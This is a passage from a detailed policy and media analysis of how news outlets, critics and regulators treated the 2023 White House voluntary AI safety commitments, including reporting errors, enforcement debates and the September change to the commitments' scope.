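AP's word "oversight" was too strong in every version of the story. In the commitments document, the word appears only in the preamble, which lists oversight and new laws as things that would still be needed. The companies promised testing that they would design themselves, "drawing on independent domain experts". Nothing in the document lets a tester delay a release. AP's warning about the lack of an auditor softened the claim.

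Other outlets stayed closer to the text. The Post wrote that the companies would let independent security experts test their systems before release, but omitted the fact sheet's qualification that experts would do the testing "in part". The Times kept those words in the version the Honolulu Star-Advertiser ran. NPR's story on Michigan Public gave the upcoming DEF CON hacking convention in Las Vegas as an example of outside testing, but said it was unclear who would do the rest. Bloomberg was the most exact and explained that companies did not need approval from any specific outside group before releasing a product.

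Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Inflection, one of the companies making the commitments, also overstated them. He told AP after the meeting that the companies had committed to sharing their red-teamers' methods with rival developers. The document commits them only to "work toward" sharing information, through a forum that "can facilitate" exchanges about attempts to get around safeguards.

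McCallum's mistaken claim that test results would be public has better support than most of the errors. In the White House transcript of the speech she quoted, Biden describes the companies' obligation as testing their systems and "making the results of these assessments public". The preamble, on the first page of the commitments document, uses almost the same words. Only the sixth commitment, several pages in, adds the exception for dangerous capabilities, with the phrase "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". The document does not specify who would judge what was responsible, so in practice the company would decide.

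The phrase "on a regular basis" is harder to explain, because it appears in neither White House text. The companies were to report when they released a significant new model in scope, not at set intervals. The BBC and the Times both used the phrase in very similar bulleted lists. In both, for example, people can "spot" AI "by implementing watermarks". Either one newsroom borrowed from the other or both drew on a third summary.

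Bartz and Hu went furthest on bias, writing that the companies had pledged to focus on ensuring that the technology was "free of bias". The seventh commitment is to prioritize research on avoiding harmful bias. The White House fact sheet may have contributed to this wording, since in it the companies also commit to "rolling out AI that mitigates" such dangers, though mitigating bias only means reducing it.

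### Who wrote the terms

AP described the AI safeguards as "set by" the White House in its headline and "brokered" in its first sentence. The Indian newspaper Telangana Today ran a copy of the story, *Tech firms agree to meet AI safeguards set by the White House* (2023), and used a third verb, "proposed", in its summary line. These verbs describe quite different events, since a government that sets a standard decides what is safe enough, while a broker finds terms that the other parties will accept.

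The available evidence favours "brokered". The fullest account is *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a profile of the White House deputy chief of staff Bruce Reed that survives as a repost, apparently from Politico Magazine. According to the profile, the administration told the chief executives at the May meeting to come back in a month with ideas for the rules that should govern their industry. Reed's office then worked with the companies on a document "laying out what the firms might agree to". *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, published in The Batch, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gave the administration a larger role, saying that officials formulated the terms "in consultation with tech leaders".

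None of these accounts shows who drafted which sentence. "Set by" had some basis, since the White House started the process and published the text, and the companies may have accepted terms they disliked. But anyone who read only AP's headline would have missed that the companies helped choose the promises the public would later judge them by. That omission made the deal look stricter, although the headline did not misstate what the companies had to do.

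### Neutral errors and errors that undersold the deal

Some slips did not change how strong the commitments looked. VentureBeat accurately quoted the fact sheet, in which the companies promise to develop "advanced" AI systems for society's greatest challenges, but the commitments document has "frontier" instead. The BBC wrote of an agreement "signed on Friday", but the published document has no signatures and the transcript of Biden's remarks records no signing. The wording probably misled nobody, since people often say "sign" when they mean "join".

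A few errors made the commitments look weaker. AP left audio out of its description of the watermarking commitment until the final version of its story. The Times wrote that the companies had committed to strict cybersecurity around the "data and code" behind language models, with "no specificity about what that means". The third commitment actually protects unreleased model weights. "No specificity" describes the fact sheet better than the document, which names some measures, such as limits on staff access and secure storage. These are still vague, and the Times was right that companies would want to protect such property anyway, as Fist also observed.

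### Early deadlines and the shorter text

Many of these mistakes could have come from working quickly from the fact sheet. Telangana Today stamped its AP copy 2:55 p.m., which would be 5:25 a.m. in Washington if the newspaper used Indian time. AP's first version quotes the fact sheet's phrase "carried out in part by independent experts". TechRadar's *AI companies voluntarily commit to better safety and transparency* quotes a White House statement the site received, and those words also appear in the fact sheet. A reporter with only that text could not have known about the scope clause. AP's corrections fit this explanation, because they improved the story on the points where the two White House texts differ.

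The explanation works less well for the watermark. An official had told reporters on Thursday that the system would label audio and video, so the correct information was available before anyone published, even to people without the longer document. Axios quoted a phrase found only in that document and still described the watermark incorrectly. Lack of time doesn't fully explain the omissions either, since the BBC and the Times both had time to quote Biden's Friday afternoon speech but didn't mention the scope clause.

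The White House's summary was broader than the commitments themselves, and journalists who followed it repeated the exaggeration. Their errors do not necessarily mean that they favoured the deal. The stories in AP, the Post, Axios and the Times that overstated the commitments also questioned whether the companies would keep them.

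## The case that the commitments were weak, and the replies

The main criticisms of the commitments were published eight hours before Biden announced them. In their 5 a.m. Wall Street Journal story, Siddiqui and Seetharaman wrote, before quoting any official, that the commitments lacked enforcement and overlapped with existing practice. They gave several examples of the overlap. OpenAI had spent about six months with outside experts before launching GPT-4, and in April it had begun paying researchers who found security gaps. Its image generator already put a rainbow mark on pictures, though company policy let users remove it, and Google had said that spring that it would embed identifying data in AI images.

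Further down in their article, the reporters noted that the companies did not have to disclose anything about their training data, the material a model learns from. The other common complaint, that the wording was vague, appeared in the New York Times later the same day.

### Two judgements in the New York Times

The Times news story, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted, treats the deal mainly as politics. Its reporters expected industry to oppose the coming executive order more than the commitments, which would not restrain the companies' plans or hinder their technology. They also thought the deal let the companies show that they were dealing with AI thoughtfully. They called the rules "largely the lowest common denominator" and said each company could interpret them differently.

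The phrase implies that the seven companies all had to agree, so they settled for what the least willing would accept. The Times supported this claim with the cybersecurity commitment, a poor example because the reporters had misdescribed what that commitment protects. The release of model weights is a better example. Meta lets anyone download some of its most advanced models, while most of the other companies are more reluctant. Ee and O'Brien found no consensus in the announcement about when a company should release its model weights, and the commitments leave the decision to each company.

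The phrase describes the testing commitment less accurately. The White House wanted every company to adopt testing practices that OpenAI and some others already followed, so any company that had done less was promising to expand its testing.

The Times also mentioned that Chinese government hackers had just broken into the emails of US officials, apparently with a Microsoft private key. The reporters took this as a sign that even the most careful companies are vulnerable. That is true, but companies would be just as vulnerable under a binding law.

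Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the Times, assessed each of the eight commitments in *How Do the White House's A.I. Commitments Stack Up?*, published on 22 July. He pointed out that the companies already red-teamed their models, and he thought their promise to do so left open what kind of testing they would do. He considered the promise to protect model weights straightforward, since the companies had good reason to do it anyway. He found the promise to prioritize research on societal risks extremely fuzzy. Roose concluded that the deal was mostly symbolic but still a reasonable first step, and he gave the White House credit for getting fierce rivals to agree to anything.

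### Four complaints against the text

Nearly every critic mentioned enforcement. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington advocacy group, noted in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) that the White House had described no way of holding the companies accountable. Robert Seamans, a management professor at New York University, made the same point in *Making Sense of Tech Companies' AI Commitments to the White House*. Jeremy Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, thought the administration could do little to a company that drifted from its promises except shame it in public. He was also one of the few journalists to explain that the pledges did nothing about models already on the market, in *There may be less to Meta's White House A.I. pledge* (2023).

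The red-teaming commitment shows that the complaint is partly right. A company that released a powerful new model without outside testing would break its commitment, and the public might notice, because the companies also promised to disclose their red-teaming procedures in their reports. But there was no auditor and no penalty, so the company would risk only its reputation. Nor did a bad test result have to stop a release. Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the companies did not explain how test results would affect release decisions, or whether outside experts would test the final version of a model or an earlier one.

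Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, had already given the administration's answer in the Journal's first story. "We're going to hold them accountable for their execution," he told Siddiqui and Seetharaman, and he said both the companies and the government would need to do more. He also said the commitments set external checks in motion, but the story does not identify who would carry out those checks or mention any penalty. His assurance therefore depended on political pressure, which could last only as long as the administration wanted to apply it.

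The Journal, the Times, Kahn, Seamans and the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog complained that the companies had promised what they already did. The complaint is strong against the fourth commitment, on rewards for outsiders who report flaws. OpenAI already had such a programme, and a company with an older bug bounty could comply by adding its AI systems to it. But the White House text covers "unsafe behaviors" as well as ordinary security holes, and a chatbot can give dangerous advice when its software is working normally. A company that paid only for software bugs would therefore have had to widen its programme.

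A public promise to continue an existing practice also has some value if the company might otherwise stop. Brandie Nonnecke, who directed a technology policy centre at the University of California, Berkeley, noted that technology companies had recently cut trust and safety staff first during layoffs. In *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*, Nonnecke (2023) considered the timing of the commitments critical for this reason.

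VentureBeat quoted another reply, from Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist and former White House adviser. He wrote that even voluntary efforts help organizations learn how to structure themselves for AI governance, and he thought they showed that guardrails were not "the end of innovation". Both benefits would mostly come later, when regulators could point to companies that had already coped with guardrails.

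Vagueness drew the most detailed criticism. In Consumer Watchdog's *The White House AI Guidelines*, Justin Kloczko asked what kind of information the companies would have to share with governments and found "no specificity". The second commitment does name subjects, including dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. But it sets no minimum amount, timetable or rule about who receives what, and the companies are to engage with governments "as appropriate". A company could therefore join a forum, share nothing important and still say it had complied.

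The second commitment nevertheless had an early result. Ee and O'Brien reported that five days after the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for identifying good safety practice and enabling independent evaluations. Amazon, Meta and Inflection were not among the founders. The speed suggests that the four companies had been planning the forum before the White House event, so the commitment may have described a project already under way.

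Critics also made mistakes. Kloczko wrote for Consumer Watchdog that nothing in the agreement explained what the testing required, but the commitments document lists several areas that need "significant attention", including weapons and bias. He also wrote that the watermarking commitment excluded chatbots. The exception he cited is for obviously artificial content, such as an assistant's default voice. A chatbot's written answers are exempt, but that is because the commitment never covered text.

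Seamans and Kahn asked who would choose the outside testers, which the document does not say. Seamans also asked what standard the testers would use to judge a product safe, how long testing would take, and whether the government would certify the testers.

Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete", which is partly right. The list of dangers for red-teaming is concrete, and so is the list of contents for each public report. The seventh commitment is not concrete, because the companies commit "generally" to empowering safety teams, advancing research and protecting children without specifying any amount of money, staff or work.

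The most serious omission was training data. Experts told the Journal that information about it was crucial for combating bias, preventing copyright abuse and understanding what models can do. The complaint is correct. The obvious place for this information was the sixth commitment, on public reports, but a company could cover every subject listed there thoroughly without revealing any source of its training data.

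Kahn also asked Meta how it could promise to protect model weights while giving them away. A spokesperson replied that open access let a wide community find and fix flaws. Kahn was unconvinced, because anyone who has the weights can adjust them to remove the safeguards. He wrote that the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model had leaked online, and that another leak like it would "clearly violate the pledge".

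Kahn's criticism goes too far. The third commitment covers unreleased weights of models above the current frontier, and it requires precautions, which can fail without a company breaking its promise. Kahn also relied on the fact sheet's statement that companies should release weights "only when intended and when security risks are considered", which does not appear in the commitments document. The shorter fact sheet misled Kahn, as it had misled reporters who wrote more favourably.

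Tim Fist of CNAS thought there should probably be limits on how widely a developer can distribute a model that could threaten national security. The Washington Times (2023) observed that the deal did not directly stop developers in Russia and China from making dangerous products, and Seamans noted that Apple and Elon Musk's xAI were absent. A voluntary agreement with American companies could not have stopped developers in Russia and China, but the White House could have invited Apple.

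### Agreement on weakness, disagreement on the remedy

The week after the announcement, Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech's voluntary AI safety commitments* quoted two academics who expected little from the deal. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, suspected that the wording was vague because the companies would not accept anything firmer. "There's no teeth here," she said. Nonnecke, days before her more favourable essay, said the companies wanted to help develop "the test by which they will be graded". Zients had said that the companies couldn't grade their own homework, but Nonnecke objected that an outside grader would be little use if the companies also wrote the test.

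Bender also objected to the specific wording about self-replicating models, which she thought reflected hype about AI becoming autonomous and taking over rather than "grounded thinking about actual risks". Ee and O'Brien, by contrast, welcomed the focus on the most advanced systems. More precise commitments would therefore not have satisfied every critic. Bender also guessed that Nvidia and IBM had not joined because they did not share the belief that superhuman AI was coming, but both companies joined in September.

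Market analysts were divided too. Avivah Litan of the research firm Gartner called the commitments disappointing and saw more promise in Schumer's plans for legislation, since Congress could penalize companies that broke a law. She admitted Congress had a terrible record on technology. Ritu Jyoti of IDC, another research firm, called the companies' assurances a great start but wanted more concrete action to follow.

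*White House Announces Artificial Intelligence Vows From Big Tech*, published by the Daily Caller News Foundation, a news service linked to the conservative website The Daily Caller, reported that experts were "unimpressed". Jake Denton of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, called the commitments "toothless" and predicted that "everything will continue on essentially as normal". The article mentioned that Microsoft's chief technology officer had hosted a fundraiser attended by Biden in June. Denton saw the fundraiser as a sign that Microsoft was in charge and the administration was "just along for the ride".

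Charles Sauer, who runs the free-market Market Institute, took almost the opposite view, telling the same reporter that the government was "strong-arming these companies" and that he wanted a "separation of tech and state". Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, thought the commitments were "a good place to start" but would at best buy time. Of the three experts the headline described as unimpressed, one thought the deal did nothing, one thought the government was doing too much, and one gave the deal qualified approval.

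The table shows what several critics wanted next. Denton is not in it because the article quotes no proposal from him.

| Critic | Affiliation | Preferred next step |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Barrett | New York University | Laws on transparency and privacy, and more research on risks |
| Caitriona Fitzgerald | EPIC | Enforceable rules from Congress and federal regulators |
| Justin Kloczko | Consumer Watchdog | An executive order that makes existing federal AI guidelines compulsory |
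| Emily Bender | University of Washington | Regulation in the public interest, without compromise with the companies |
| Avivah Litan | Gartner | Enforceable US law and an international effort |
| Samuel Hammond | Foundation for American Innovation | Agreement on which rules need the force of law |
| Charles Sauer | Market Institute | Less government involvement in new technology |

Critics on the left and right called the commitments "toothless" or something similar, but a stricter deal would not have satisfied them all. It would have pleased Fitzgerald and Kloczko and probably annoyed Sauer.

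### How quotation changed the critics' position

The Times made Barrett's view look harsher than it was by including only his argument that the commitments were unenforceable, so Congress needed to legislate. VentureBeat reported that he said this after calling the commitments "an important first step" and praising the promise to test models thoroughly before release instead of waiting for problems to appear in public use.

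In the Times story, Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, called the deal "an important first step", a phrase that Barrett, an academic critic, also used. Someone who read only the Times would have seen Clegg praising the deal and Barrett criticizing it, though both had described it in the same words. Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection more modestly called it a "small but positive first step". The executives and Barrett differed mainly about how urgently a law should follow.

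AP and other outlets quoted the advocate James Steyer of Common Sense Media, who doubted the commitments because of the industry's record of breaking voluntary pledges. His objection would have applied to almost any voluntary commitments, however well drafted. EPIC and Consumer Watchdog published their criticism on their own websites. Fitzgerald's statement for EPIC treated the White House as an ally in asking for more. It began by thanking the administration for using its powers, and said that "we both agree" that voluntary commitments were not enough.

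Anna Makanju of OpenAI called the announcement part of the company's "ongoing collaboration" with governments and others, and Amazon said it supported the commitments. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in a blog post that Microsoft would also support a "licensing regime for highly capable models", according to O'Brien and Miller. That position does not fit easily with the view that the industry wanted no regulation, although licensing can also keep competitors out.

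### The value of getting rivals to agree

Others supported Roose's point about rivals. Nonnecke argued that AI companies compete fiercely and keep secrets from one another, yet often face the same weaknesses, and that sharing information would speed up safety work. She cited the Frontier Model Forum as evidence that the companies knew this. Ee and O'Brien added that a White House endorsement could ease researchers' worry that antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, might limit joint work on safety.

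Cooperation among the largest companies can also harm everyone else. Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, told NPR in a story carried by Michigan Public that established firms could "game it to benefit them" while newcomers had no say. This worry is hard to reconcile with the complaint that the commitments changed very little, because a promise that imposes no burden does not put a start-up at much of a disadvantage. The scope clause also excluded any model below the frontier.

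Menaldo's argument is stronger as a prediction about later law. If Congress built on the commitments, the biggest companies would already have helped choose the starting point for the law. O'Brien and Miller reported a similar concern among experts and smaller competitors, who feared that the cost of complying with regulation would push small firms out.

Nonnecke gave the fullest defence of the voluntary approach. She argued that American courts might strike down a law that forced AI companies to open their models and data to outsiders. In *Washington Post v. McManus*, a court had ruled that a Maryland law violated the First Amendment by compelling online platforms to publish information about political advertisements. Voluntary disclosure avoids this problem. However, the plaintiffs in that case were newspapers, and a court might treat an AI developer differently.

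Nonnecke also credited the companies with more than they had promised. She wrote that they had committed to tools to give auditors and researchers access to data and models. The only comparable tools in the commitments document are for checking whether a company's system made a particular image or recording. Bounties encourage outsiders to look for flaws but do not entitle them to see the training data or the inside of a model.

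Her harsh remarks to Tech Brew can be reconciled with her essay's claim of a "game-changer." In both, she judged the commitments weaker than the European Union's planned AI law. In the essay, she also compared them with what a divided US Congress was likely to pass, and by that standard she thought they might be the strongest steps possible.

### Could breaking a public promise count as deception?

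Nonnecke's first reason for optimism was that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could hold the companies to account. Two law firms had already argued this. Davis Wright Tremaine told clients that failing to keep the commitments "could expose" a company to action under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. Kelley Drye went further in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), published on 25 July, predicting that the FTC "probably will" find ways to enforce them.

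Kelley Drye noted that senior officials from each company had publicly affirmed the eight principles at the White House, and that Microsoft, Google and OpenAI had also discussed them on their own websites. The FTC can act against a company that breaks a promise to consumers, including a promise to follow voluntary principles, whether the company made it in a privacy policy, a blog post or a public forum. The agency had brought numerous cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two programmes for transferring Europeans' personal data to the United States.

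Careful drafting would not necessarily protect a company. The FTC judges a statement by the overall impression it leaves on a reasonable consumer, so a company could mislead people with words that a contract lawyer would find harmless. State authorities have almost identical powers and could act even if the FTC chose not to.

The firm acknowledged the limits. It accepted Roose's criticism that words such as "developing" and "prioritizing" gave the companies leeway, but it named testing and public reporting as commitments that the FTC could already act on. It also admitted that most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, so judges have ruled on such claims less often than the number of cases might suggest. And the FTC could enforce only what the companies had promised, so it could not use the commitments to demand disclosure of training data, which no company had offered.

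The legal test for deception is a further obstacle. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* explains that deception means a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. "Material" roughly means important enough to affect a consumer's decision. Someone might choose a chatbot because its maker promised outside safety testing, but the way a company guarded its unreleased weights is much less likely to have persuaded anyone to subscribe.

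The scope clause would give a company another defence. If the FTC brought a case about a model already on sale in July 2023, the company could answer that it had promised nothing about that model. The agency might reply that the company's announcement led customers to think the commitments covered more models, and the outcome would depend on what the company had published.

FTC statements after July 2023 support parts of the theory but don't settle it. In January 2024, the agency warned companies that sell access to AI models to keep their commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made", MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises* reported. That wording helps Kelley Drye's case, but the warning was about personal and business data. In June, Samuel Levine, the agency's head of consumer protection, said companies' claims about their AI had to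 be "truthful and substantiated", according to Axios' *FTC consumer chief fires warning on false AI claims* (2024). He was talking about how companies use AI and what it can do, not about promises of future safety work.

The legal question was still open in 2026. Reed Smith describes a policy, proposed by the FTC on 1 July that year, that would apply the deception standard to companies that steer their AI systems against consumers' reasonable expectations. The International Center for Law & Economics examined what major AI providers had told consumers and replied that the agency might have no viable basis for enforcement. Although this dispute is about AI output rather than the 2023 commitments, it involves the same difficulty of finding a specific promise that misled someone.

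Levine had also given a reason to doubt that enforcing promises would be enough. In a speech on 19 September 2023, *A Progress Report on Key Priorities, and a Warning on AI Self-Regulation* (Levine, 2023), he argued that self-regulation can work when it has clear goals, an independent body to run it, and a legal framework with an outside enforcer. He found some of these conditions missing in AI, where people did not agree on the goals. He was speaking for himself and did not mention the commitments.

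His main example was online privacy. In 2000, the FTC voted three to two to ask Congress for a privacy law. Less than 18 months later it dropped the request and chose instead to hold online services to their own privacy policies, an approach close to what Kelley Drye proposed for AI. The companies still decided what the policies allowed. Levine considered the result a failure, citing a survey in which eight in ten adults felt they had little or no control over how companies used their data. He added that the industry's voluntary efforts had sped up while the FTC was asking for a law and collapsed once it stopped.

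## The eight companies added in September 2023

On 12 September 2023, eight more companies accepted the commitments: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Biden had announced the July round in person, but Zients and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo hosted this one. The White House called the commitments "an important bridge to government action" and said it was developing an executive order. The administration had expected to start issuing orders on AI that summer. An official told CNN (2023) that the administration had made a lot of progress but would not say when the orders would appear.

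The same official said that the companies that signed in July trained large AI systems, while the new group included firms that sold to other businesses or did creative work. Adobe makes Photoshop, and Stability AI makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Scale AI provided data services to OpenAI and other companies. According to Axios' *More tech companies take White House AI safety pledge* (2023), Adobe was urging the other signatories to back the FAIR Act, which would protect people's rights to their digital likenesses.

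Microsoft's president and Nvidia's chief scientist were due to testify at a Senate hearing on AI on the day of the announcement. The next day, Schumer was to host a closed forum on AI regulation for labour and civil rights advocates and executives including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and Sundar Pichai. IBM and Palantir were expected at both the White House and the forum.

### How seven outlets reported the announcement

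The comparison below covers CNN, Axios, NPR, the New York Times, the Washington Post, The Verge and FedScoop, but not Reuters or Decrypt.

All seven outlets led with the new companies. NPR (2023) opened with pledges from "eight more big tech companies". The New York Times story, which ran in India as Deccan Herald's *White House says 8 more companies have pledged to make AI safe*, opened similarly, as did FedScoop's *Eight more tech companies join White House commitment to manage AI risks*. The Washington Post's story, reposted by Blogsia as *Nvidia, Palantir, IBM and more companies join White House AI pledge*, combined the two rounds and gave a total of fifteen companies. The Times story left Meta off July's list, so its two rounds add up to fourteen.

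The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*, CNN and Axios all described the new commitments as similar to July's without explaining how they differed.

| Outlet | What was new, according to the story | Lack of penalties | Outside critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | A wider range of companies | Not mentioned | None |
| Axios | Growing industry momentum | "not legally binding" | None |
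| NPR | Eight more companies | Not mentioned | None |
| New York Times | Eight more companies | "not enforced by the government" | Merve Hickok |
| Washington Post | Companies beyond the "AI heavyweights" | Not mentioned | None |
| The Verge | A second agreement | "no punishment" | None |
| FedScoop | Eight more companies | Not mentioned | None |

The Verge was the bluntest, writing that the agreements were voluntary, "so there is no punishment if the companies fail to follow through", according to the copy on the site TechYes. The headline called the deal an "accord", although the article's web address apparently contained the word "nonbinding". The American Genius, which named Emilia David as the story's author, reworded her sentence to say that the companies would face no fines or penalties. It also listed Meta and OpenAI alongside the eight new companies and left out the other five from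 July.

The headlines were as mild as July's. Axios, Deccan Herald, the Post, The Verge and FedScoop all presented the news as an agreement, and none used the word "voluntary" in the headline. A trade site did, in *More companies agree to Biden's voluntary commitment plan for managing AI risks*, and described the deal as more than a handshake but "not quite a binding contract". Deccan Herald's headline made the strongest claim, that the companies had pledged "to make AI safe", when they had pledged to test their systems and report on them.

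Some July stories had described the watermarking promise incorrectly, and the September stories were vague about it. The Post mentioned only images, which was accurate but incomplete. The other outlets that covered watermarking referred to AI-generated "content" or "material". None of them said explicitly that the promise extended to text, but readers could still have assumed it did.

Reporters also disagreed about whose idea the commitments were. In July, the Times described the companies as under pressure from Biden, but in September it wrote that the first companies had "initiated an industry-led effort". But on the same day, Finkle wrote for Nvidia, in *NVIDIA Lends Support to Washington's Efforts to Ensure AI Safety*, that the administration had developed the commitments. The Verge used the word "negotiated", which best fits the evidence from July.

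There was little new criticism. DailyAI, a small news site, said Palantir's participation raised eyebrows because the company was known for military AI and domestic surveillance. In the Times, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit research group, said that technology companies had "outsized resources" and many ways to influence policymakers. She was objecting to the industry's role in the debate over regulation, and the story does not quote her on the commitments.

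### The revised scope clause

The July scope clause limited the promises about particular models to those more powerful than the industry's frontier, which included GPT-4. The White House's September document, *Voluntary AI Commitments*, instead applies them to any model that is more powerful overall than the "current most advanced model produced by the company" that made the promises, so a model can be covered without surpassing the industry's frontier.

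Suppose GPT-4 scores 90 on a hypothetical scale of overall power, which neither document provides, and a smaller company's best model scores 60. The company then releases a model that scores 75. Under the July wording, the promises about particular models do not cover the release, because 75 is below the industry's frontier. Under the September wording they do, because 75 is above the company's previous best. The company has then promised to have outside experts help test the model, to protect its weights before release and to publish a report on what it can and cannot do.

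| New model | Score | July wording | September wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved flagship, weaker than GPT-4 | 75 | Outside | Inside |
| Small, cheap model | 50 | Outside | Outside |
| Model stronger than GPT-4 | 95 | Inside | Inside |

It is harder to say whether the commitments would cover a later model that scored 70. It would beat the company's best model from September but not its new flagship, so coverage depends on what "current" means, which the July clause had also left unclear.

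The new test also has an odd gap. The July clause compared a new model with models that companies had released, while the September clause compares it with the best model the company has "produced", which, read literally, includes unreleased models. A company with a very strong unreleased model could therefore release a slightly weaker one that the September promises would not cover, even if it beat everything else on the market. This was probably a remote possibility for most of the eight companies, and in practice the September wording was much broader than July's.

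The second round mattered mostly because of this change. Tim Fist of CNAS noted in July that the first seven companies included most of those with the expertise and computing power to build frontier systems. Few of the eight newcomers were therefore likely to produce a model above the frontier soon. If they had accepted the July text, the five of its eight commitments that covered only such models might have had no effect on them for years.

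The September text dropped the focus on frontier models that Ee and O'Brien had welcomed. It applied the same commitments to much weaker models, and testing whether those could help with biological weapons might be a waste of effort.

The White House appears to have anticipated this problem, because other edits loosened the terms. Companies were to test for the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". The White House also recognized, in a new sentence, that companies have different responsibilities depending on their role in developing AI. Red-teaming and information sharing now had to be consistent with privacy laws, regulations and "contractual obligations". A supplier such as Scale AI might therefore learn of a danger while working for a customer but be unable to tell anyone because of its contract.

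These qualifications are reasonable for a company that makes photo-editing software, but the document does not specify who decides what is relevant. They also did not fully adapt the terms to the new companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argued that some commitments were a poor match for some signatories, such as the promise to secure model weights, which also applied to companies that mostly did not develop models.

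The September document also lacks the July preamble, in which the White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations. The September announcement partly replaced that language by calling the commitments a "bridge to government action", and the administration still said it would pursue bipartisan legislation. But "government action" is looser than "binding obligations", since it could mean an executive order addressed mainly to federal agencies. NPR wrote that the pledges "are seen as" a bridge, without making clear that this was the White House's own description. FedScoop attributed the description to the fact sheet.

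### No news report found on the change

A search found no news report that mentioned the change in scope. The Post came closest, reporting that an administration official said the commitments would apply to "the next system released by each of the companies". That roughly describes the September clause for a company whose next system is its best so far, but it is wrong for one that next releases something smaller. The Post did not mention that the July commitments had used a different test, and its readers may have taken "each of the companies" to mean all fifteen, even though the July text exempted any new model below the frontier.

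The official's remark to CNN that the new companies were of a different kind might also have led a reporter to ask whether they had promised the same things. But the announcement gave reporters little reason to ask, because it lists the eight commitments in almost the same words as July's fact sheet and omits both scope clauses. Only someone who compared the two longer documents would have noticed the difference.

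Lawyers and specialists had noticed the limit in July, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* had explained it to a general audience. In September, even a law firm, Akin Gump, missed the revision. Its *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) described the new pledges as "mirroring" the old ones. The earliest source found that compares the two clauses is the study by Wang and colleagues, published two years later.

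Readers therefore missed the main changes. The July promises did not cover ordinary new models, but the September promises by the eight companies often did. The September version also gave those companies more room to decide which tests were relevant. Reporting both changes would have made the September deal look stronger in one respect and weaker in another, so omitting them did not clearly favour either side.

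It is also unclear whether the new clause replaced the old one for the first seven companies. Wang and colleagues write that the White House "modified the scope of the commitments", which could mean that the change applied to every company. The September document refers only to companies "making this commitment", and the announcement does not say that July's companies accepted new terms. If they had not, Meta could have released a model better than its last but weaker than GPT-4 without breaking any promise about testing, while Cohere could not. A reporter could have settled this by asking the White House or one of the seven companies.

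### Less scrutiny than in July

The outlets that covered both rounds asked fewer questions the second time. In July, NPR questioned how the White House would enforce the commitments and quoted an academic critic. In September, it raised no doubts and quoted no critics in a story of about 200 words. Axios noted in July that there was no timeline for outside checks. In September, it still acknowledged that the pledges were not legally binding, but it quoted only Zients and Adobe's general counsel, who was "really excited" about the White House's involvement.

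The Post's tone also changed. In July, Zakrzewski (2023) called the deal the White House's "most ambitious step to date" on the risks of AI, and the story included Steyer's warning about voluntary pledges. The September story treated the new signatures as "another signal" of the administration's continued interest. It included a favourable quotation from Adobe but quoted no critics.

In September, CNN, Axios, the Times and the Post all quoted a written statement from Zients about harnessing AI's benefits, managing its risks and moving "very fast", making it the most common quotation. Three of the seven stories quoted an executive from one of the new companies, and only the Times quoted an outside critic.

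Several things other than approval could explain this. CNN, NPR and the Post published before the afternoon meeting, when they had little except official material. Editors may also have thought that readers already knew the commitments were voluntary, and the Senate forum was expected to feature better-known names. These reasons justify brief coverage, but not the assumption that the text was unchanged.

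The second round also seems to have received less attention, though this is harder to establish because a search can easily miss stories that outlets have since moved or put behind a paywall. A search found far fewer stories than for July, and none from AP or AFP, whose July reports had reached many local outlets. There was also no presidential speech to cover. CNN quoted Biden's July remarks, and FedScoop used a photograph of him from the July event.

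The Times was a partial exception to the decline in scrutiny. Its September story is only eight paragraphs long in the reprint and has nothing as sharp as the phrase "lowest common denominator" in its July story. But it reported in the second paragraph that the government would not enforce the commitments, a point the July story didn't reach until the eleventh.

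## What policymakers did with the commitments, 2023–2024

News coverage of the commitments had little visible effect on federal policy in 2023 and 2024. Many senators agreed with the sceptical reporters that the promises needed a law behind them, but some had already been pressing the companies for months. White House officials had also announced an executive order before the first stories appeared. Of the three frames, the first-step frame best describes what the government did next, but it came from the White House.

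### Three tests of influence

A policy can resemble news coverage without owing anything to it, because senators and reporters read the same White House texts and listened to some of the same experts. Three questions help to separate influence from resemblance:

1. Did the policy come after the coverage, or had officials already planned it?
2. Did officials cite news reports, or repeat wording that was peculiar to them?
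3. Could officials and reporters have taken the idea from the same source?

Mistakes can help answer the second question. A senator who thought AI would be "free of bias" under the deal would probably have got the idea from Reuters, since neither White House text promises that. But answering the questions can't reveal influence that left no record, such as an aide mentioning an article to a senator.

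### Senators in the first week

On the day of the announcement, Schumer commended Biden and said that meeting the challenges of AI "requires legislation to build and expand on" the president's actions, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Statement On President Biden Securing Safety Commitments*. Mark Warner of Virginia, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the commitments the same day but also wanted some regulation, according to his office's *Statement of U.S. Sen. Mark R. Warner on White House Action* (2023). His concern predated the press coverage, since he had written to several AI companies in April to ask about their security practices.

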